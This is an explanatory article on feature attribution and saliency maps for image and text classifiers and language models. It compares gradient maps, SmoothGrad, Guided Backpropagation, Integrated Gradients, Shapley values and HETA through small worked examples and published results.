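# Saliency maps and feature attribution in images and text: what they measure and how they differ

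## What an attribution is, for pixels and for words

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, that measure how much each part mattered to one of the model's outputs. For example, an image classifier is a program trained on labelled photographs. Given a new photograph, it returns a number, called the class score, for each label it was trained on. An attribution for the label "dog" gives each pixel a score for how much it mattered to the "dog" class score. If the input is a sentence, each word gets a score instead. People usually see these scores as a heat map laid over the photograph or as a sentence with some words coloured in, and either picture is commonly called a saliency map.

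Developers often use saliency maps to catch models that get the right answer for a bad reason. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions several known cases. Heat maps showed that some disease classifiers were responding to marks doctors had left on medical images, and a classifier that seemed to recognise horses turned out to rely on watermarks. Whether a map can reveal such a flaw depends on what its scores measure. That varies by method, and different methods often produce conflicting maps for the same model and input.

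### A function that returns scores

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any function φ(x, f) that takes an input x with d parts and a model f, and returns d real numbers. A function that returned random numbers would meet this definition, so meeting it doesn't show that a method's scores are useful.

The user also has to pick which output to explain. A photograph of a dog next to a cat has one map for "dog" and another for "cat", so *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) lists a target label alongside the input and the model. Many methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for absence, such as an all-black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) includes the baseline in its definition of attribution, so every score under that definition is a contribution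 relative to the chosen baseline.

The scores can be coarse or fine. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that the coarsest scores only mark each word as important or not important. Finer scores show each word's degree of importance. Some graded maps contain only positive numbers, which show strength alone. Others also contain negative numbers, which mark parts of the input that count against the output. Sundararajan and colleagues computed a signed map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The rims of the lesions were positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network attends to the boundary of a lesion. A map without signs would have shown strong scores across the whole lesion, hiding the difference between rim and interior.

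### Two meanings of "saliency"

The term "saliency map" has an older use in the study of vision, where it means a map of which parts of a scene draw people's eyes first. Researchers record gaze with eye trackers and write programs to predict it. For CAT2000, one of the larger collections of gaze data, 24 people viewed each of 4,000 images for five seconds. Predictions of gaze are useful in video compression, for instance, which can store less data for regions that viewers are unlikely to look at.

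*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score and called the result a class saliency map. "Saliency" here does not refer to where people look. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that the name was later applied to highlighted text by analogy with the computer vision technique.

Gaze maps and attribution maps are easy to confuse because they can look much the same. But a gaze map can be checked against recorded gaze, while there is usually no record of what a model relied on to check an attribution against. One photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues used shows a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and part of the attribution fell on the leaf. That might be a mistake if the map were predicting where people look, but it may be a correct account of the classifier, since an object's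 surroundings can help to identify it.

### Pixels and tokens

To a model, an image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Each number can change slightly and the result is still an image. Even a small image of 100 by 100 has 10,000 pixels, and one pixel on its own means almost nothing, since a grey dot could belong to a dog, a pavement or a cloud. So people read a heat map by its regions. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, likewise name regions rather than pixels as the natural features of an image, and words as the natural features of text.

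A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has far fewer tokens than an image has pixels. The movie-review sentences in one standard dataset, SST2, have about 20 tokens, and the full reviews in another, IMDB, are about ten times as long. Each word also means something alone, so a single coloured word can be informative. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the decisions of a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" was a trigger for "yes or no", which is plainly a quirk of the training data.

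A word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that nobody can "flip" or "increase" a word as they could a yes/no value or a number. Language models internally convert each token into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Those numbers can change smoothly, but a point a short way from the embedding of "terrible" will usually not be the embedding of any word.

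This creates a problem that barely arises with pixels. The gradient, which lists how steeply the class score rises or falls as each input number changes, has one entry for every number in the embedding. A reader wants one score per word, so something has to collapse several hundred entries into one. Colour images need a collapse too, but only from the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes. For words there are several customs:

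- the mean of the entries, which can be negative;
- the L1 norm (the sum of their sizes) or the L2 norm (the length of the gradient as an arrow), neither of which can be negative;
- the dot product with the embedding, which multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results, and which can be negative.

With the same model and the same gradients, the choice of scoring method can change which token ranks higher. Suppose token A has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (1, 1), and token B has gradient (1, 1) and embedding (2, 2). By the length of the gradient, A scores 5 and B about 1.4, so A matters more. By the dot product of gradient and embedding, A scores −1 and B scores 4, so B matters more and A counts against the output.

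The same thing happens with real models. In a film-review sentence that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, a language model from 2018, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by gradient length and the lowest by dot product. If a developer suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names, the first map would have supported that suspicion and the second would have counted against it.

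To test which way of collapsing a token's gradient into one number was most reliable, they set up a case with a known answer. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data and added training examples in which those tokens alone decided the label. They then confirmed that the trained models used them: accuracy was close to 100% on test texts where only the planted tokens indicated the label, and 50% for models that had never seen the tokens. A good attribution should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. Over nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, the share of top places that went to planted tokens in BERT was 0.87 to 1.00 for the norms, 0.34 to 0.46 for the mean and 0.29 to 0.59 for the dot product. For LSTMs, an older kind of network, the dot product found every planted token when a single token decided the label, while the L2 norm scored only about 0.5 in six of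 the nine combinations. No method was best in every case. Anyone who uses token gradients still has to choose one, and the best choice for a current model could be different again, since both kinds of model tested are now old.

### What stands for absence

Baselines also differ between images and text. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For object recognition they use a black image, which is a valid input, and a person sees nothing in it. For text they use an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no word. Their defense is that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

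Even a black baseline is not always neutral. Boggust and colleagues describe an X-ray in which black pixels indicate a fracture. Those pixels match an all-black baseline, so they appear unimportant. In text, the usual alternatives to zeros are to replace the word with a mask token (a placeholder from the model's training) or to delete it, which can break the sentence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This seems the right question, but it has no general answer.

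### Two small models

Even when the input, output and baseline are fixed, the word "important" is ambiguous. Two models with two inputs each are enough to show this. The inputs, x1 and x2, can stand for two patches of an image or two words of a text, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

The "either" model computes min(1, x1 + x2). Its score reaches 1 once either input is fully present, and adding the other doesn't raise it. A sentiment model might treat a review containing both "awful" and "dreadful" this way, since either word alone would be enough to show that the review is negative.

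The "both" model computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Its score stays at 0 until the inputs add up to more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when both are fully present. An example is an image label that requires both a rider and a horse.

Set both inputs to 1 and take (0, 0) as the baseline. Each model then has a score of 1 on the input and 0 on the baseline, so from the outside they look identical. Now ask how important x1 is. (The answer for x2 is the same, because the inputs are interchangeable.)

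| Quantity | How to get it for x1 | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how much the score changes when x1 changes very slightly | slope of the score at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity: how much the score falls when x1 goes and x2 stays | score at (1, 1) minus score at (0, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Sufficiency: how much of the score remains when only x1 is shown | score at (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

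In the "either" model, the inputs sum to 2, well past the point where the score levels off, so a small change to x1 doesn't affect the score. Removing x1 doesn't affect it either, because x1 or x2 alone is enough to produce the full score. In the "both" model, slightly changing x1 or removing it does affect the score, and x1 alone isn't enough to produce the full score.

Shrikumar and colleagues drew the "either" model as a tiny network to criticize methods based on gradients and methods based on removing one input at a time. Both kinds of method give zero to two inputs that together produce the entire output. The criticism is fair if the user wants to know where the score came from, but less fair if the user wants to know what would happen if x1 disappeared, since the output would stay the same.

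Requiring completeness does not avoid the choice. An attribution method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score on the input and the score on the baseline, which is 1 here. In every row of the table, the two inputs' values add up to 0 or 2, so none of the rows satisfies completeness. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete, but they give each input one half in both models, so they cannot be used to distinguish the models.

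Papers on attribution use "sensitivity" in two senses. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, reserve it for the effect of a small change, and use "saliency" for the contribution an input actually made. Sundararajan and colleagues use "Sensitivity" as the name of a rule, which says that if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and the predictions differ, that part must get a nonzero score. Gradients measure sensitivity in the first sense but break Sundararajan and colleagues' rule.

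Necessity and sufficiency also apply to groups of inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if the prediction stays within a small tolerance of the original when only that set is kept, and necessary if the prediction drops to within that tolerance of its baseline value when the set is removed. In the "either" model, x1 alone is sufficient, but a necessary set must contain both inputs. The "both" model is the reverse, with x1 alone necessary and both inputs needed for sufficiency. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set would return one input for the "either" model and omit the other, without indicating that the other is also sufficient.

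In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) found such difficulties in networks trained on data built from logical AND and OR, the functions the "both" and "either" models compute when their inputs are 0 or 1. For such data, one can list which inputs carry enough information to settle the answer. No method they analysed captured all the needed information in every scenario, and many gave scores above zero to irrelevant inputs.

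The distinction between necessity and sufficiency matters in practice for text. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a hate speech classifier applied to the sentence "I hate women". In a perfect classifier, the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. They found that different levels of necessity and sufficiency for words that name social groups were associated with different kinds of false alarm. If "women" is close to sufficient, the classifier will probably flag harmless sentences about women. If the word is barely necessary, the classifier may flag sentences like "I hate oranges". A single importance score would not separate these two faults, which need different fixes.

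### Faithful, plausible, and how to test

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model did, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, since an explanation can easily have one quality without the other. For example, a heat map that highlights the dog but not the background is plausible. If the classifier was using the background, the map is unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading.

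For the "either" model at (1, 1), a blank map accurately shows sensitivity and a map with both inputs fully lit accurately shows sufficiency, so two maps that look like opposites can both match the model. Boggust and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is too broad a goal for judging methods, and observe that methods commonly pass some tests of it and fail others. It makes more sense to ask whether a map is faithful about a stated quantity.

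Two common tests do this by intervening on the input. A deletion test removes the highest-scored parts first and measures how fast the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline, restores the highest-scored parts first, and measures how fast the output rises. In both tests, a faster change is taken as the sign of a better attribution. Deletion takes the output of the "either" model from 1 to 1 to 0, and that of the "both" model from 1 to 0 to 0. The two inputs are interchangeable, so every ranking of them gives the same curve for a given model. The difference between the curves therefore comes entirely from the models, even though the attribution for the "both" model would usually be read as the better one.

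## Gradients as a measure of sensitivity

Sensitivity usually takes the least computation of these quantities. Developers train a network by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to find how steeply the output rises or falls with each weight. Continuing the procedure to the input also gives the slope for each pixel. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues proposed drawing these slopes as a map, and many later methods are attempts to fix its faults.

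### The plain gradient map

Importance is easy to define if the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b. Here I is the image as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot. A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ it behaves roughly as if it did. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

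S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

The weights now depend on the image, so every photograph has its own map. Simonyan and colleagues computed it in four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and pick the class score for one label.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of that score, which has three numbers per pixel in a colour image.
3. Drop the minus signs.
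4. Keep the largest of the three numbers for each pixel.

A pixel with slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets a score of 0.7. A small change to that pixel's green value would noticeably change the class score.

The third step discards the signs of the slopes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the method out of their comparison because a map without signs can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. In photographs, though, the sign of a slope may mean little. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe a dark ball on a bright background. Brightening the ball's pixels makes it harder to see, so their slopes are negative. For a white ball on a dark background, the slopes are positive. The signs therefore reflect the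 ball's colour, even though both pictures show a ball equally well. Smilkov and colleagues did find the signs informative in a dataset of handwritten digits, where the digits are always white.

### Finding objects without boxes

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 round of ILSVRC, an image-recognition contest. The localisation task required entrants to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Simonyan's team had trained their network only on labels, with no boxes, so they had to use the map to position the box.

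"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the saliency map as a starting point for drawing a box around an object. The brightest pixels may not cover the whole object, because a network may recognise a dog mostly by its face, and the map may then leave the body dark. The method therefore took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background's. A segmentation program used these samples to divide the whole image by colour, which could extend the object from the face to the rest of the dog. The box went around the largest connected region of the object.

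With five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, a good result in 2013 for a network that had not been trained to locate objects. The winner, which was trained on bounding boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before was also trained on bounding boxes but did worse than the new method, with an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset.

The contest result is weaker evidence that the map is a good attribution. It shows that large slopes tend to fall on the object, but colour segmentation helped produce the boxes, and the contest scored them by where the object was. If a classifier relied on the background, a faithful map would have highlighted the background and scored worse.

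### From pixels to words

For text, the backward pass stops at the embeddings. The two most common ways to reduce a word's gradient to one number, its length and its dot product with the embedding, often disagree because they measure different changes. The length is the fastest rate at which the model's score can change when the embedding moves slightly in any direction. The dot product is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding grows or shrinks without changing direction. It also roughly estimates how much the word adds to the score compared with an embedding of zeros.

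Suppose a sentiment model reads "not dull" and its embeddings have only two numbers. "Not" has embedding (2, 0) and gradient (0, 3), while "dull" has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (−1, 0). The gradient's length is 3 for "not" and 1 for "dull", but its dot product with the embedding is 0 for "not" and −2 for "dull". A map of lengths would therefore highlight "not", while a map of dot products would leave it blank. The gradient for "not" is at a right angle to its embedding, so the model's output is very sensitive to that word but doesn't change when its embedding grows or shrinks slightly.

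Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) compared the two scores on the same models in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. They gave a language model only the highest-scored words of a text, then added more until it predicted the same next word as it did from the full text. A good ranking should need few words. They also had a model translate sentences one at a time, then joined unrelated sentences in pairs and did the same with their translations. For each translated word, they checked whether the highest-scored words came from the wrong sentence.

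| Result in Vafa and colleagues | Gradient length | Dot product with embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed, template prompts | 22.5 | 38.0 |
| Tokens needed, narrative passages | 60.2 | 68.3 |
| Selections that included a source word from the wrong sentence | 6% | 42% |
| Top source word matched a human word alignment | 63% | 40% |

The length did better in each of these comparisons, but Bastings and colleagues found the opposite for LSTMs when a single planted token decided the label. Neither score did well in absolute terms. A search that tried out words directly needed only 7.1 tokens for the template prompts and 17.9 for the narrative passages. This is not very surprising, because the test rewards small sets of words that are sufficient, whereas slopes measure sensitivity.

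### Words have no small changes

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input. A pixel can come close to such a change by moving one brightness level out of the usual 256. Replacing "terrible" with "fine" makes the embedding jump from one point to another, and the gradient describes only the effect of the very start of that jump.

For example, suppose that moving the embedding a fraction t of the way from one word to another changes the score by t − 2t². The slope at the start is 1, so at t = 0.01 the gradient predicts a rise of 0.01, close to the true rise of 0.0098. At t = 1, where the second word has fully replaced the first, the gradient predicts a rise of 1, but the score falls by 1. Only the embeddings at t = 0 and t = 1 correspond to words, so the accurate prediction at t = 0.01 is for a text that nobody could write.

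*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the error of a gradient's prediction, which is half the curvature along the step multiplied by the square of the step's length. Smaller steps therefore reduce the error. A pixel can change by as little as one brightness level, but replacing a word requires a step at least as long as the distance to the nearest other word.

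### Flat scores and noisy slopes

Gradients can also miss important features even where small changes are possible. In the "either" model, both inputs have a slope of zero because the score has already levelled off, which is called saturation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in real networks, where some slopes can be close to zero for features the model depends on heavily.

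Gradient maps of photographs are also often noisy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that these pixels might be central to the network's decision, or that the gradient might fluctuate so quickly that its value at one exact input means little.

In one experiment, researchers gradually changed an image into another that people couldn't tell apart from it, and tracked the slope of the network's score with respect to a single pixel. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the slope swung widely. A simple function can behave the same way. The score x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 away from x, so for practical purposes it is a straight line with a slope of 1. But its exact slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11.

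Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the slopes over a neighbourhood. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map M for each copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

For the wavy line, the average is very close to 1. For photographs, "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

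Smilkov and colleagues inspected smoothed maps for 200 randomly chosen images and found them consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. But they judged this by eye, and one of their two criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object and not the background. That tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. They called their explanation of the noise a conjecture and allowed that the sharpening might have other causes.

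SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. At (1, 1) in the "either" model, noise of this size almost never brings the sum of the inputs below 1, so nearly all the slopes in the average are still zero.

### Sensitivity is not importance

Even a constant, nonzero slope may not be what a person means by importance. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments will be worth $105,000 and $10,000. The first contributes more than ten times as much to the total, even though the second has a slope almost ten times as large (10 versus 1.05).

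Both rankings are correct. Slopes help someone decide where to put one more dollar, while contributions explain where the $115,000 came from. Ancona and colleagues call methods that measure slopes local and methods that measure contributions global. People who ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" usually seem to want an explanation of its score, so they need contributions, which a plain gradient map doesn't provide.

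Gradients are still the right measure for some purposes, such as studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool the classifier. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and that people have exploited this to make such images. For someone worried about these attacks, it is useful to know which pixels the network is most sensitive to, whether or not they contributed much to the original score.

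The simplest way to turn slopes into contributions is to multiply each slope by the value of its input. This method, called gradient times input, gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000 for the two investments. The dot product of gradient and embedding applies the same method to text, summing the products over the components of each word's embedding.

Multiplying each input's slope by its value gives exact contributions for a weighted sum. For other models it can go wrong, because the slope may change between zero and the input. In the "both" model at (1, 1), each input has a slope of 1 and a value of 1, so the contributions add up to 2, although the score is 1. In the "either" model, they add up to 0.

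Multiplying by the input creates problems with images too. If black is stored as 0, black pixels get a score of zero, so the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The multiplication makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image will produce an edge in the map even when the gradients have none.

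### Changing the backward pass

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation produce cleaner pictures by changing how backpropagation handles ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When computing a true gradient, the backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. DeconvNet, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced to show what the units inside a network respond to, ignores that input and lets a signal through only if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which requires both conditions.

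| Unit's input, forward pass | Signal arriving, backward pass | True gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues used a network with no max-pooling layers. They found that DeconvNet gave poor pictures for the network's higher layers, while Guided Backpropagation gave sharp ones. They also pointed out that neither method computes a true gradient, so neither measures sensitivity in the strict sense.

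It's hard to say what the methods measure instead. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Guided Backpropagation highlights a pixel only if a path of active units with positive slopes at every step connects it to the output. Wang and colleagues consider it a clear drawback that neither method can identify anything that lowers the output. For example, if stripes reduce the score for "horse", the map for "horse" won't show it.

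Guided Backpropagation can also miss evidence in favour of a label. Suppose brightening a patch of the image partly suppresses a unit, and that unit lowers the class score. Brightening the patch then raises the score, because the two negative slopes multiply to a positive one. But the signal reaching the unit on the backward pass is negative, so the method sets it to zero and the patch does not show up in the saliency map.

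In Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, Guided Backpropagation often gave the sharpest maps, but it tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds. When a photograph contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog, it was also the worst method at producing a different map for each label. This is a serious fault because a map for "cat" that looks like the map for "dog" can't explain why the network chose one label over the other. In tests that randomise the network's weights, Guided Backpropagation's maps also change much less than they should, so their sharpness probably comes largely from the photograph rather than from what the network has learned.

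### Second derivatives for language models

For a model that writes text, the output to explain is usually the log-probability of the next token, and the inputs are all the tokens before it. Some recent methods for these models also use second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change and together form a table called the Hessian. An older method, Integrated Hessians, uses this table to score pairs of inputs, which suits a phrase like "not dull", where the effect of one word depends on the other.

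HETA, from Pramanik and colleagues, gives each earlier token a score built from three quantities:

- a gate, which estimates from the model's attention how much information flows from the token to the position of the prediction;
- curvature, which is the size of the second derivatives for the token's embedding;
- information, which is how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when a mask replaces the token.

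The score is gate × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × information). It can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full Hessian would have over four trillion entries, which is too many to compute. HETA instead estimates the curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require writing out the full matrix. The estimate covers only second derivatives within each token's own embedding, so the curvature term leaves out interactions between tokens.

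Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with plain token gradients by intervening inside language models. They took the tokens each method ranked highest, replaced their internal signals with signals from another run, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between a token's rank and its measured effect was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. Among HETA's ten highest-ranked tokens, 12% had almost no effect, compared with 35% for token gradients. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. This is strong evidence that HETA identifies the tokens these models used better than plain gradients do.

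Some of the other results are less convincing. On a standard deletion test, HETA scored 0.60, barely above GiLOT, an earlier method, at 0.59, but well above Integrated Gradients at 0.52. Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs that each joined an irrelevant piece of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by subtracting the share of attribution on the story from the share on the relevant evidence. The shares add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1, yet they report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J. Either the definition or the numbers must be wrong, and it would be unwise to rely on this test until the error is resolved.

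It's also doubtful how much of HETA's advantage comes from second derivatives. Pramanik and colleagues justify using them by pointing to flat regions, with the example max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). At (0, 0) its slopes are zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. But the second derivatives there are also zero, because a flat function has no curvature. Second derivatives can help where the slope is zero at a peak or valley, but in a flat region only a larger change to the input can reveal the dependence. HETA makes such a change when it masks a token.

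The experiments with parts of HETA removed fit this reading. Curvature alone gave the least stable scores, which varied more than three times as much as those of the full method when Pramanik and colleagues added slight noise to the embeddings. They also removed each quantity in turn, and removing curvature did the least damage on all six measures. The share of cases in which the top five tokens included real evidence still fell from 86% to 77% without curvature, compared with 73% without information and 70% without the gate. Replacing curvature with squared gradients lowered the score on a deletion test from 0.61 to 0.52, but also cut the running time for 1,000 texts from 455 seconds to 240. So second derivatives seem to add something that gradients lack, but most of HETA's improvement over plain gradients probably comes from masking tokens and tracing attention.

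## Dividing the score with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Gradient times input gives scores with the wrong total when the slope changes between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the slope along the path between them. Shapley values instead average the effect of adding a feature to different groups of the other features. Both methods are complete, meaning that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

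### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For a photograph and a black baseline, the path is a series of images that brighten steadily from black to the full photograph. The score for input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, and α is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the average slope for input i along the path, and the factor in front is how much that input changes from start to end. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), just as the small climbs and descents on a walk add up to the difference in height between its two ends.

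On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the "either" model's score levels off at the halfway point. The slope for each input is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5, and each input gets an attribution of 0.5. The "both" model is flat in the first half and has slopes of 1 in the second, so each of its inputs also gets 0.5.

For a real network, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

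IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × [slope at point 1 + … + slope at point m]

With m = 5, two of the five points fall in the first half of the path, so the inputs get 0.4 each in the "either" model and 0.6 each in the "both" model. This difference is purely approximation error, and it is detectable from completeness because the totals are 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 1. With 101 points, the scores are 0.495 and 0.505. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

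Completeness also lets people add up attributions over groups of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. They found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions, which led them to find a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms.

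### Averaging over orders

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's winnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the model's score. The calculation starts with every input absent and adds the inputs one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

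In the "either" model, whichever input comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. In the "both" model, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so every input gets 0.5 in both models, as with Integrated Gradients.

The usual formula groups together the orders that have the same inputs before i. For d inputs,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

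The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs.

The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, x1 is always the smaller number, so only x1 has a nonzero slope, and Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input half, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the score at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

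### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every experimental test they could think of mixed up faults in the attribution method with faults in the model. With a fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and these four axioms:

- Dummy: an input that the model doesn't use gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
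- Symmetry: two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.

The axioms therefore don't determine whether the attributions for min(x1, x2) should be 1 and 0 or a half each. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry, but this result doesn't cover Shapley values, which average over many paths. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected versions, one of which replaces symmetry with a stronger condition called symmetric monotonicity.

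Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that approximate a model by adding up one number per input that is present, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. These are completeness (which they call local accuracy), zero scores for missing inputs, and consistency. Consistency means that an input's score can't fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every set of other inputs as before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gave a corrected proof whose conditions include symmetry.

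It isn't obvious that an attribution should satisfy all of these conditions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and keep only linearity.

### Estimating Shapley values with SHAP

Exact Shapley values require the score for every subset of the inputs. A sentence of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and a 100-by-100-pixel image has 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist.

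Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates the values from a manageable number of subsets. One way is to draw random orders and average the changes. Another, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Choose some subsets of the inputs and run the model with only those inputs present.
2. Describe each subset by a list z of ones and zeros, with 1 for a present input.
3. Fit the weighted sum φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M to the model's scores, where M is the number of inputs.
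4. Read off the fitted coefficients as the Shapley values.

The regression weights each subset by its size. A subset with k of the M inputs has weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. In a 20-token sentence, a subset with one token has a weight of 0.05, while a subset with ten tokens has a weight of about one millionth, partly because there are 184,756 subsets of ten. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Lundberg and Lee reported that Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders does for similar accuracy.

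SHAP also has to define the score when some inputs are absent. It usually replaces the missing inputs with values from other examples and averages the resulting scores. The interventional version draws these values regardless of the inputs that are present, while the conditional version draws only values consistent with them.

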